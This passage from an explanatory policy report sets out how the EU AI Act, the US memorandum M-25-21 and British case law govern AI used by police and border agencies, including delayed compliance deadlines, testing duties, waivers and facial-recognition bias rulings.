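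Some systems may fall outside these duties. The Act's preamble excludes from its definition of AI software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Court of Justice ruled out self-learning systems for screening air passengers, and an agency could comply by writing its criteria by hand. Those criteria are easier to inspect but can be just as wrong, and the software that applies them may not be covered by the Act's rules on testing and data.

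Developers assess most high-risk police and border systems themselves, but biometric systems sometimes need an outside assessor. National authorities supervise the market and can order a system's withdrawal. Companies that breach the high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police and border systems. Public authorities have until August 2030 for many systems already in use. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One prohibits police from using only a profile or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. Another prohibits live facial recognition in public places, except for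 purposes such as finding a kidnap victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime.

Supporters of the delay argued that developers could not comply while the technical standards were unfinished, and a rule requiring "appropriate" accuracy is hard to follow until that term is defined. But the delay hurts people whom police misidentify in the meantime, because agencies can buy and install systems under the old rules for another year.

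### US federal agencies and British police

Civilian agencies of the US government follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it lists several law enforcement uses that are presumed to qualify. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it for the results expected in real use and write an impact assessment that covers the quality of the data. The agency must then monitor the system, train the operators, and give people affected a way to appeal. An agency that cannot see a supplier's code or data must use black-box testing.

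Agencies had a year to comply and are supposed to stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements. This penalty is clearer than those in most of the military rules, but each agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The phrase "principal basis" also gives agencies some room, because a border force can argue that a risk score is only one of several things its guards consider. M-25-21 exempts national security systems. NSPM-11 calls for similar rules for those systems, but only to the extent appropriate.

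M-25-21 does not bind state and local police, who make most arrests in the United States. A suspect's protection against a wrong face match depends on the city. Detroit police must follow the rules in the settlement with Robert Williams, but police elsewhere may have no similar rules.

Britain has no statute specifically for police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, together with human rights, equality and data protection law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, in his challenge to South Wales Police. The judges held that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found that the force had never properly tried to establish that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sexual bias, as its equality duty required. The court rejected the force's argument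 that having officers check each match was enough, because officers can also misidentify people.

That ruling comes closest in British law to a duty to validate, and it binds the police force, not the supplier. But it requires only reasonable enquiries and sets no acceptable error rate, and the 2026 judgment in favour of the Metropolitan Police dealt with discretion, not accuracy. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", which, like the campaigners' phrase, leaves open whether a 20-second check is enough.

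The ICO can fine a police force or order it to stop processing personal data unlawfully, but only if the ICO knows about the problem. It learned of the bias in the national database's software more than a year after police chiefs did. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition. Unless Parliament passes one, no statute will set the threshold for a match, and police chiefs will still be able to lower it without outside approval, as they did in 2024.
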